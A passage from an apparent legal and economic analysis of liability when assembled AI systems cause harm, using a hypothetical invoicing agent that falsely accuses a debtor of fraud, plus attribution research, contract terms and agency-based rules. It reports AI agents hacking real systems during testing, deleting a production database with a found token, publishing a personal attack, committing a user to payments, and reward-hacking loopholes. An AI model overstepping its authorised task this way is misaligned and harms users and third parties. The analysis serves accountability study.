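Model developers have had the most warning. Research on feedback loops dates from at least 2024, and OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A large developer could hardly claim now to be surprised that a model may go beyond its instructions when its first methods fail.

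A developer could still argue that these incidents involved a different kind of harm. OpenAI's agents were doing cybersecurity tasks under reduced safeguards, and the company later found in a test that using its public product's instructions and software could make the main model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A developer could learn little from break-ins under those conditions about letters from an accounts office. The gym case weakens this defence because it began with a private customer and an everyday request. *Agents of Chaos* weakens it further, since the failures it reports include agents sharing libellous claims with one another.

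OpenAI is in a much worse position over the Hugging Face attack than a typical developer would be, because it had seen agents communicating and getting onto the internet weeks earlier. It can argue that the people who saw those early signs were not the ones who handled the July outage, but a court may treat what its employees separately knew as the company's combined knowledge. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios, and those documents could show who knew what before the tests resumed.

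Professional assemblers, such as consultants who build these systems for clients, have also had clear notice since August 2026 at the latest. Within a day of the first news report on the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, linked the case to risks already identified in its guidance (ASD, 2026). These included agents finding loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user meant. ASD advised people to review and approve an agent's actions, especially when it might affect other users. The gym customer worked for a company that sells AI products, so a court might reasonably expect more of him than of most people in his class.

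Foreseeability can count against several parties for the same harm. In its advice, ASD warned businesses that run online services that agents may find and exploit flaws quickly and at scale, so the gym's software supplier could find it harder to argue that nobody would have expected a customer's assistant to misuse the booking system.

The wholesaler is a more difficult case. ASD wrote its notice partly for small businesses, but the notice was about "AI agents", and the accounts staff thought they had a drafting tool, so they could easily have missed the warning. This would help the wholesaler if the debtor had to prove that the wholesaler should have anticipated a goal-directed system, but the debtor probably needs to prove less. Anyone in the office, even without having heard of reward hacking, could have foreseen that unread letters about money might contain a serious mistake.

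The date matters too, because courts judge a defendant by what it could have known when it acted. If the letter had gone out in February 2025, the wholesaler and the developer could both have cited Hammond and colleagues, specialists who still considered emergent goals speculative. By December 2026, that argument would be much weaker for the developer and only a little weaker for the wholesaler. California's AB 316, which still allows defendants to argue that harm was unforeseeable, may therefore give more protection to careless small businesses than to the companies that supply their models.

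The makers of the scheduler and the notes service have the strongest claim that they could not have foreseen the harm. They could not have learned from these incidents which customers had connected a language model, or what the model was writing. The connector's maker has a slightly weaker claim because it knows that its product sends messages to outsiders. If it advertises the connector for use with AI models, it can expect that nobody will read some of those messages before they are sent.

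## Whether the harm can be traced to a part

Even if somebody could have foreseen the letter, a debtor making a claim based on fault must also show that one party's carelessness, or a defect in one party's product, caused its loss. Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did (the "but for" test). A driver who ran a red light caused a crash if stopping would have prevented it.

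### Too many causes, or none

The invoice system's letter had many "but for" causes, meaning things without which there would have been no letter. They include the notes, the scheduler, the connector, the model and the sentence that an employee typed into the first prompt. Even the debtor's failure to pay is one, because payment would have ended the daily runs. The "but for" test can exclude things that made no difference, such as a backup program on the same computer, but it does not rank the causes that remain.

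The opposite problem would arise if the wholesaler had installed two connectors, one for email and one for text messages, and both had delivered the accusation to the same clients at the same moment. If either message alone would have driven the clients away, neither connector is a "but for" cause. Each supplier could truthfully say that the debtor would have lost the €500,000 even without its connector.

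American courts have faced this problem in cases about fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire that the railway had started merged with another of unknown origin and burned the claimant's timber. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made the railway pay for the whole loss. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* now treats two events as causes of a harm if each would have been enough to produce it alone. Under this rule, neither connector's supplier can escape liability by arguing that the other connector would have caused the harm anyway, but the rule doesn't help a court divide the loss between them.

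### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count how many other things would have to change before a given part became decisive, meaning that its removal would change the outcome. If the smallest such number is k, the part's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

Voting is the standard example. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

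In the original invoice system, removing any one part is enough to stop the letter, so the notes, the scheduler and the connector each have a degree of 1. In the version with two connectors, removing one stops the letter only if the other is already gone, so k is 1 and each connector has a degree of 1/2. The notes and the scheduler still have a degree of 1.

This handles duplicated parts better than the "but for" test, because neither connector's degree drops to zero. It does not rank the parts in the original case. The degrees are also not shares of liability, since they can add up to more than 1. A court that treated them as shares would hold a connector that delivered the accusation half as liable as the scheduler, and adding a third connector would cut each connector's degree to 1/3.

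Chockler and Halpern treat knowledge separately from responsibility, through a "degree of blame" that depends on what a person believed at the time. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of the marksmen knows which. The one who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, the scheduler's maker could be fully responsible for the letter in the causal sense but almost blameless, because it had no reason to think its timer would help send an accusation.

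### Finding the faulty step in a log

Software developers face a similar problem when a group of AI agents fails at a task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents into a dataset called Who&When. They looked for the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is close to the "but for" test, with the added rule that the earliest such mistake gets the blame. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent and step at fault, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

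The researchers then asked language models to find the same errors using the logs. At best, the models named the correct agent 53.5% of the time and the correct step 14.2% of the time.

Methods published in 2026 do much better, often by reorganising the log before looking for the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which later steps used the results of earlier ones. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model build a similar map and follow it backwards, checking the log as it goes. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a program on a language model's internal activity while that model reads the log, and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the wording of each entry.

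| Work | Failures tested | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, systems that a program assembled | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, the one system that engineers designed by hand | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | The same hand-designed system | not measured | 33.3% |
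| Duan and colleagues | Other natural failures | not measured | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | Errors that researchers inserted | 85.1% | 90.9% |

The scores for inserted errors may be misleading, though they look high enough for use in court. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the benchmark behind them. In one of its systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those cases scored almost perfectly, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, apparently because they had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, which was a side effect of the experiment.

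For natural failures, the best methods identify the right agent in almost three-quarters of cases, but the right step in only about half or fewer. A civil claimant usually has to show that their case is more likely true than not. A step accuracy of 33% or even 53% would give a judge little reason to rely on a method alone, although its average accuracy is not the probability that it is right about a particular letter.

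There may also be no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked 289 logs independently differed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. Often they disagreed about what the system should have done, such as whether it should have searched the web before writing any code. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by marking reasonable answers wrong. This is more encouraging for developers, who can investigate several possible faults, than for a court, where honest experts for the debtor and the wholesaler could blame different parts.

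How a fault is defined can also decide the result. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame the earliest mistake unless a later part had the job of catching it and missed it, in which case they blame the later part. Suppose the wholesaler had told an employee to check every letter, and the employee had overlooked the accusation. If the earliest mistake always counted as the fault, the fault would lie with the model, and its developer might have to pay, whereas under Chen and Wang's definition it would lie with the employee, and so with the wholesaler.

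All these methods look for a bad step in a single run. The decision to let the connector write to anyone came weeks before the letter, so it would not appear as a step in that morning's log. A method that used only the log would probably identify the model's false draft as the cause, since it is the one entry with an obvious error, and miss the permission that made the draft dangerous.

### Running the system again

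Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators cannot tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished log. They want investigators to restore the system to a point before the failure, change one thing in the history it receives, and let it continue.

For the invoice system, an expert could restore the software as it was on the morning of the letter and run it 100 times with the notes and 100 times without them. Many runs are necessary because the model's answers vary. If 12 of the runs with the notes produced an accusation and only one of the runs without them did, that would be good evidence that the notes contributed.

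Restoring a system exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it made every copy match the original. The mismatches never changed the final result of the task, so their practical importance is uncertain. Still, an expert who checked only that two reruns agreed could wrongly conclude that they matched the original run.

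The debtor may also be unable to replay the system exactly if its model runs on the developer's own computers, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time of the trial. Even if replay is possible, it may help only modestly. Chen and colleagues found that letting an investigating program rerun the system raised its step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Maps of who contributed

Some lawyers want to trace harm to people instead of software steps. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry that an AI system's independence hides the human choices behind it, and that blame then falls on whoever was closest to the harm. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

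The "operational agency graph" maps how people, companies and AI systems each contributed to the harm. It also records three features of the AI system that serve as proxies for the elements of human fault. The system's pursuit of goals is evidence of intent, its ability to predict results is evidence of foresight, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care people took. This does not make the system a legal person. The features are meant to help a court trace fault to the developers, deployers and users who shaped the system.

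A graph of the invoice system would connect the prompt to one employee, the notes, scheduler and connector to three others, and the model to its developer. The evidence about safeguards would be the most useful, because it would show that nobody had limited the connector's recipients or arranged for anyone to read the letters. The evidence about goals is riskier, because investigators could mistake the system's persistent pursuit of payment for a sign of the staff's intent, when none of them intended a campaign against the debtor.

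Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, would have companies create the evidence while the system is running. A provenance record would show which party maintained each component, what each component did, and what each party knew or should have known. They measure a party's causal contribution, κ, as

κ = P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm without that party's decisions)

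With the invented figures above, the notes would contribute 0.12 − 0.01, or 0.11. The scheduler would contribute 0.12, because nothing would have run without it. The scheduler, a simple timer, therefore scores slightly higher than the notes, which steered the model away from polite letters.

Hu and colleagues avoid an absurd result by holding a party responsible in proportion to its contribution only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This would probably excuse the scheduler's maker but not the developer or the wholesaler. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators and certifiers, that could have closed the gap but did not. The condition is sensible, but it means that foreseeability largely determines who is responsible, and a court can consider foreseeability without calculating κ.

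### Compulsory logs and verifiable identities

Handovers between agents leave no record unless someone keeps one. Srinivasan argues that companies will not be able to reconstruct them afterwards, and points to automated trading and networks of connected devices, where investigators have struggled to explain failures that spread from one system to another. A court cannot divide fault between companies if nobody knows what passed between their agents.

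She therefore wants regulators to require a log entry at every handover, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify. Otherwise, someone falsely accused might learn from a perfect log that "agent C" sent the accusation, but not whom to sue.

Research on failure logs supports her decision to include instructions. Chen and colleagues found that removing the inputs from their logs cut step accuracy from 30% to 19%, and removing information about the system's configuration cut it to 23%. The wholesaler's notes file left out the full prompt and the search results, so it would be a poor substitute for a full log. A useful logging rule would also cover changes to settings, which are the best evidence of what the assembler did.

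Technical standards for identifying agents and recording their actions were being developed by June 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, with identity and authentication among its main research priorities. NIST had also published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity, had published conventions for logging agents' actions, tool calls and decisions. Srinivasan concludes that the main thing missing is a law requiring companies to use such tools.

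The suppliers' identities would matter little in the invoice case, since the wholesaler knew all four, but they would matter a great deal if an agent had picked an unknown company's agent while running. A rule about handovers between agents might not cover the invoice system, because its scheduler and connector were not agents.

### Inferring fault from what happened

Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, thinks courts can often manage without this evidence. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," she told Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact without examining the car's data.

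Courts reasoned this way long before computers. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who could not show what had gone wrong inside. The court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless, and left the owner to explain the accident. A false accusation of fraud sent to a debtor's clients is similar, because a business that takes reasonable care over its letters does not normally send one.

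The inference is strongest when one party controlled the thing that did the damage. The warehouse owner controlled the barrel, and the wholesaler controlled the assembled system. The four suppliers each controlled only one part, so the letter alone is little evidence against any of them. California's highest court extended the inference to a group in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the court required all the doctors and nurses who had handled him to explain their conduct. But they had all owed him care while he was unconscious, whereas the scheduler's maker did not know the debtor existed.

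*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) takes a position between Lior's and Srinivasan's. Yao would use the log of instructions and actions as the main evidence, but only to find where the system departed from the task someone had authorised. A court would not have to trace every cause. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The task covered seeking meetings but not committing him to a large payment.

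Another of his examples is closer to the letter. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and not read the post before it went out.

Yao compares a system that drifts from its task to a worker who abandons work for a private errand, for which the employer is not usually liable. If the letter resulted from such drift, the wholesaler would have a better defence and the developer would face a greater risk of liability. But Gervais and Nay suggest that a prompt works like a job description. If so, the letter was arguably within the task, because the prompt set no limits. The log would show what the employee typed, but a judge would have to decide what those words authorised.

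### Which answers depend on tracing

Tracing the harm to one program matters least if a compensation fund pays, because a plan like Beckers and Teubner's does not require the victim to identify which one was at fault.

Assembler liability requires only a little more proof. The debtor would have to show that the letter came from the wholesaler's system and that a reasonable precaution would have stopped it. The debtor would not have to show whether the notes or the scheduler contributed more, because the wholesaler had connected both. Lior's approach fits this claim well.

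Even if the developer could be held liable without fault, the debtor would still have to show that the model caused the harm. This is fairly easy for a false accusation that the model wrote, and much harder for a large number of polite reminders. To prove the developer negligent, the debtor would also have to connect the letter to a particular failure in training, testing or warnings.

Joint liability also requires some tracing. A claimant under the European directive must still link the harm to a defective product, although presumptions can make this easier to prove. A regulator can fine a business for breaching a duty set in advance without tracing any harm, but a victim who sues over the same breach must show that compliance would have prevented the loss.

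Which part was faulty therefore matters less to most victims than the technical research might suggest. It matters more to the businesses once one of them has paid. A wholesaler that wanted the developer to refund half of the €500,000 would need good evidence about the model, and could have agreed in its contract to keep the necessary logs. But if the wholesaler were bankrupt, the debtor would have to pursue the developer or a tool supplier, and would need those logs as much as any business in the chain.

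## Which party could have prevented the harm, and at what cost

Many economists think liability should depend mainly on which business could have prevented the harm most cheaply, because the threat of having to pay damages helps only if it falls on someone who can reduce the danger. Logs may show what each part did on the morning of the letter, but they don't show which business could have stopped it at the lowest cost. The PocketOS deletion is a useful test because both the victim and one of its suppliers published accounts of it.

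### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes how PocketOS, the car rental software company he founded, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

The agent found a token that Crane says he had created to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's API, the interface that other programs use. Railway's software deleted the live volume without requiring confirmation, apparently along with its backups.

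The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. People arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

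Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and had broken its safety rules. The command and the token are better evidence than this reply, which Crane calls a confession and gives too much weight. A model can write a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it describes what produced the action.

### What each business could have done

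Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from damaging live systems, but he argues that its rule against destructive commands was only text in a system prompt, which he calls "advisory, not enforcing."

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while there was no grace period when a program deleted one through the API.

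Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the tokens and the backups. Crane claims that every Railway token gave full control of an account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that the only backups were in the deleted volume, whereas Abdelwahab says that Railway kept disaster backups elsewhere. The recovery suggests that Railway was at least partly right about the backups, although Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible.

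| Business | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The files the agent could read, and its own copies of the data | Keep the token out of reach, approve commands by hand, store a recent copy elsewhere |
| Anysphere | The program that carried out the model's commands | Block deletions in code as well as in the prompt |
| Anthropic | The model's training | Train the model to ask more reliably before doing anything irreversible |
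| Railway | The deletion command and the tokens | Delay deletions, require confirmation, make narrow tokens the default |

Railway's delay probably offered the most protection for the effort. Railway had already built the feature for its website, and it extended the feature to the API within days of the accident. The delay would also have protected against mistakes by any other model or a careless employee, while better training would only have made the mistake less likely. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such accidents tool failures. He works for Prisma, a maker of database tools that was advertising a version without a reset command, so he has an interest in the argument, but the PocketOS case supports it. By September, Railway also offered customers a command that restores a database to an earlier moment and leaves the original untouched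 (*Changelog #0306*, 2026).

Railway's part in this accident was to store data, so a law aimed only at AI developers would not cover the company that could perhaps have prevented the harm most cheaply. Yet Railway had good reason to expect that an agent might call its API. Crane notes that the company had promoted a service for connecting AI agents the day before.

PocketOS knowingly used a product sold as an agent, so the case is not evidence that ordinary tools turn into agents by accident. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, but a few dramatic failures do not show how common such accidents are. The PocketOS case is still relevant to the invoice system because in both, an ordinary part determined how much damage a model's mistake could do. That part was Railway's deletion command at PocketOS and the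 connector at the wholesaler.

### Three precautions for the invoice system

Nobody has published what the PocketOS precautions would have cost, so an invented example is needed to compare liability rules. Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that the invoice system will cause the debtor's €500,000 loss. The expected harm is then €10,000 a year (0.02 × €500,000). Three businesses could reduce it:

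- The wholesaler could limit how many times the system writes about one debt. This costs €2,000 a year and cuts the risk to a quarter.
- The model developer could make its model less willing to write accusations it cannot support. This costs €200 a year per customer and halves the risk.
- The connector's maker could limit messages to new addresses. This costs €3,000 a year and halves the risk.

If the wholesaler and the developer both act, the effects multiply, so the yearly chance falls to 0.25% (2% × ¼ × ½) and the expected harm falls to €1,250.

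| Who acts | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Connector's maker | €3,000 | €5,000 | €8,000 |
| Wholesaler and connector's maker | €5,000 | €1,250 | €6,250 |
| All three | €5,200 | €625 | €5,825 |
| Developer and connector's maker | €3,200 | €2,500 | €5,700 |
| Developer | €200 | €5,000 | €5,200 |
| Wholesaler | €2,000 | €2,500 | €4,500 |
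| Wholesaler and developer | €2,200 | €1,250 | €3,450 |

The best outcome is for the wholesaler and the developer to act and the connector's maker to do nothing. Once the other two have acted, the maker would spend €3,000 to prevent €625 of expected harm.

This is awkward for a well-known test of negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Considered alone, the connector's limit meets this test, because it costs €3,000 and prevents €5,000 of harm. A court that judged each supplier separately could therefore blame the maker for leaving out a precaution that wasn't worth having. But if the limit cost as little as Railway's delay seems to have cost, say €300, the best outcome would be for the developer and the connector's maker to act, at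 a total of €3,000. If the wholesaler acted too, it would spend €2,000 to prevent €1,875 of expected harm.

### What each liability rule would lead them to do

Assume that each business knows these figures, can pay what it owes, and takes a precaution only if that saves it money.

If only the wholesaler is liable, it spends €2,000 to save itself €7,500. The developer and the connector's maker would save nothing by acting, so they don't act. The total cost is €4,500.

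If only the developer is liable, it spends €200 to prevent €5,000 of expected harm, and the wholesaler does nothing. Precautions and remaining harm then total €5,200. The developer's precaution is by far the cheapest, at 4 cents per euro of expected harm prevented, compared with about 27 cents for the wholesaler acting alone. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. Choosing the developer here on the basis of its cost per euro would make things worse, because the wholesaler's limit removes more of the risk and a developer-only rule gives the wholesaler no reason to install it.

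Splitting the loss equally among the three does no better. The developer acts whatever the others do, because even if both had already acted, its change would prevent another €625 of harm, and its third of that is €208, slightly more than the €200 cost. With the developer's change in place, the expected harm is €5,000. The wholesaler's limit would reduce this by €3,750, but the wholesaler would save only a third of that, €1,250, by spending €2,000. The connector's maker would save €833 by spending €3,000. So only the developer acts, and the total is €5,200 again.

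The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a group whose members work separately, produce one joint output and divide all of it among themselves. If three members share equally, each receives a third of every extra euro they produce and will stop working when that third is no longer worth the effort. To work the right amount, each member would have to receive the whole of every extra euro, which is impossible when the three of them are dividing it.

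The same reasoning applies to a shared loss. If business *i* bears a share *sᵢ* of the expected harm *H*, it will spend on care *xᵢ* until

*sᵢ* × (harm prevented by the last euro of *xᵢ*) = 1

For society as a whole, spending should continue until the last euro prevents one euro of harm. The two conditions match only if each business's share of the loss, *sᵢ*, is 1, but the shares of a single loss must add up to 1.

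Holmström's proof concerns effort that people can increase gradually. In the invoice example each precaution is all or nothing, so an unequal split can work. If the wholesaler bore 70% and the developer 30%, the wholesaler would save €2,625 by acting and the developer €375. Both would act, and the total would be €3,450. Any split works if the wholesaler bears between 54% and 84% and the developer bears the rest. This range is wide, which is encouraging for courts that have to guess the shares.

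Holmström's solution was to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the whole. For example, each business might have to pay the full €500,000, with the debtor keeping one payment and the state taking the rest. Each would then have the right incentive to take care, but also a strong incentive to hide the accident or settle it quietly.

Negligence is a more familiar solution. Suppose a business owes the full loss if it skipped its reasonable precaution, and nothing otherwise. If the developer has taken its precaution, the wholesaler can spend €2,000 on its own or face €5,000 of expected liability, so it takes the precaution. The developer likewise can spend €200 or face €2,500. This produces the best total, but the debtor goes uncompensated if the letter goes out anyway, and the court has to know which precautions were reasonable.

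### How contracts can repair or undo the incentives

Contracts can sometimes correct a badly chosen rule. If only the wholesaler were liable, the developer's change would still save it €1,250 a year. It could pay the developer €500 to make the change, and both would be better off. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, parties will reach efficient deals like this whoever the law makes liable. A bank that spends millions on a model might negotiate such a deal, but a small wholesaler accepts the developer's standard terms with a click and would struggle to check whether the developer had changed anything.

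Those standard terms mostly shift risk to the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, cap what either side can claim at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and lost business. They also make the customer responsible for deciding where a person should review the model's output.

Suppose the invoice system's developer used the same terms and the wholesaler paid it €1,200 a year. After compensating the debtor, the wholesaler could recover at most €1,200 from the developer. The developer's expected cost would be €24 a year, so a change that halved the risk would save it €12 but cost €200. The change would pay for itself only if the cap were at least €20,000, or €80,000 if the wholesaler had already installed its own limit.

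The cap does not bind the debtor, who never agreed to it and can still sue the developer. The terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liability. Anthropic promises to cover claims that its service infringes intellectual property, unless the claim arises from combining the service with other companies' technology, as an assembled system does. The customer promises to cover third-party claims related to its inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's policies. The cap does not apply to either promise.

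If a developer with these terms lost to the debtor, it could therefore argue that the claim was related to the wholesaler's prompt and notes, and demand the full €500,000 from the wholesaler. The wholesaler would reply that the complaint was about what the model wrote, and that the promise does not cover claims arising from the developer's own violations of law. If the developer won this dispute, the contract would shift all of the developer's liability to the wholesaler. Under the 70/30 split, this would remove the developer's reason to act and raise the total from €3,450 to €4,500.

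Other suppliers' terms point the same way:

- Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in September 2026, limit its liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A user who lets Cursor run code without review accepts all the risks, including data loss. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates a broader clause, under which users bear the risks of Cursor's suggestions, to June 2025. Companies that negotiate their own agreement with Anysphere have different terms.
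- Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for backing up what they upload. Railway also summarises its enterprise terms as including caps on damages and indemnities in both directions.
- Zapier's *Terms of Service for Company Plan* (2023) covered a service that connects office programs, much like the wholesaler's connector. Customers acknowledged that they alone controlled the timing and content of messages, and that messages went out "only as a result of your actions".

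Crane does not say which of these terms, if any, PocketOS had accepted. For the wholesaler, their combined effect would be nearly the same as a rule making the assembler solely liable, though no legislature chose that rule. Each clause may look reasonable to the supplier that wrote it, since it cannot see the rest of the system. But together the clauses give suppliers little reason to take even cheap precautions, beyond protecting their reputations.

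The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm would ban indemnities that protect frontier developers. It would also let victims ignore clauses that limit liability or require arbitration, but it would not cover a loss as small as the debtor's.

Extending the ban on indemnities to ordinary losses would stop the developer from passing on its 30%. But if the law made the developer solely liable, the ban would also stop the wholesaler from agreeing to bear 70% in return for a lower price, the deal that would get both of them to act. Legislators could allow that deal by voiding only promises to cover the developer's own failures.

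### What the suppliers control and disclose

To split responsibility sensibly, a court or customer has to know what each supplier controls. The best survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers public information about 30 widely used agents up to 31 December 2025. It excludes tools that only write code, such as Cursor, but includes Zapier and n8n, two services that connect office programs.

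Some parties have much more control over an agent than others. OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold for ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets customers design Breeze agents that run on OpenAI's models, which the customers cannot inspect. HubSpot also cannot anticipate every use of those agents.

The business platforms most closely resemble the invoice system. People design these agents step by step, but six of the platforms can then run them without human involvement whenever an email arrives or a record changes. Zapier and Salesforce offer safeguards mainly as optional extras. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent on four of the 30 products, including n8n. A supplier that leaves out a stop button has not taken a precaution that its customers may be unable to add themselves.

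Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. The missing share was highest for business platforms, at 66%. Twenty-five of the 30 products had no published internal safety results. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents disclosed any safety tests of the agent itself. The missing information may exist privately, and some companies may have published more in 2026. But when the researchers asked the companies to correct their entries, they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

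Control can also change without the customer doing anything. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a deletion that Anthropic's automatic switch to a different model may have contributed to. After such a switch, a wholesaler that had tested its system carefully might be relying on a model it had never tested.

### Outsiders, empty pockets and unmeasured risks

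Bargaining between suppliers and customers leaves out the debtor, who had no contract with any of them about the software. If the law let nobody recover purely financial losses, the wholesaler and its suppliers would have no financial reason to bargain over precautions, and the total would stay at €10,000, all borne by the debtor. PocketOS's customers were slightly better placed because they had a contract with PocketOS, but the people waiting for their cars had no contract with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

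The example also assumed that the wholesaler could pay in full. If it owns only €100,000, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is €2,000 a year, and the debtor bears the other €8,000 of expected harm. The wholesaler would not adopt the limit, which would cost it €2,000 and save it only €1,500. The limit becomes worthwhile for the wholesaler only if it owns more than about €133,000. If the law made the developer pay whatever the wholesaler could not, the developer would act, and the total would fall from €10,000 to €5,200.

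The 2% figure is the hardest to defend, because nobody has measured how often accidental assemblies do serious harm. Only the developer should act if the true chance is 0.2%, but all three businesses should if it is 20%. The precautions might also overlap, since a model that refuses to make accusations and a limit on repeated letters guard against the same escalation. Adding the second would then prevent less harm than the example assumes.

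The developer's change is worthwhile at all three levels of risk, which is a fairly strong argument for giving the developer some of the liability. But the developer would pay €200 for every customer, including those who only use the model to summarise meetings. At a 2% risk, with the wholesaler's limit in place, the change is worth making only if at least 16% of the developer's customers run something like the invoice system. The developer is probably the only party that could find out whether that many do.

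## Whether rules for AI agents reach systems that nobody called an agent

Legislators who want to require a precaution, such as a limit on repeated letters, must first define which systems need it. Several recent proposals apply to "AI agents". The wholesaler's staff thought they had a drafting tool, and none of their four suppliers had sold them an agent, so such a rule could miss a system that behaves as the rule's supporters feared.

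### Why duties might follow agency

Most AI rules depend on what a system is for or how large its model is. Neither test separates the harmless version of the invoice system from the harmful one, because both versions used the same model and were meant to get invoices paid. The system became dangerous when it started acting on its own drafts without anyone reading them.

Agency-based regulation would make duties depend on how agent-like a system is. Its supporters argue that risk rises with autonomy, planning and the power to act, because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake and one bad step can lead to another. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe four marks of agency, each a matter of degree:

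- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without being told how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a particular objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

These four marks track the growth of the invoice system quite well. The first prompt was already underspecified, because the instruction was to write whatever message would work best. The notes and the scheduler made each letter depend on the failure of earlier ones, and the connector removed the person in between. A regulator who measured all four marks each month would have seen the risk rise while the system's purpose and model stayed the same.

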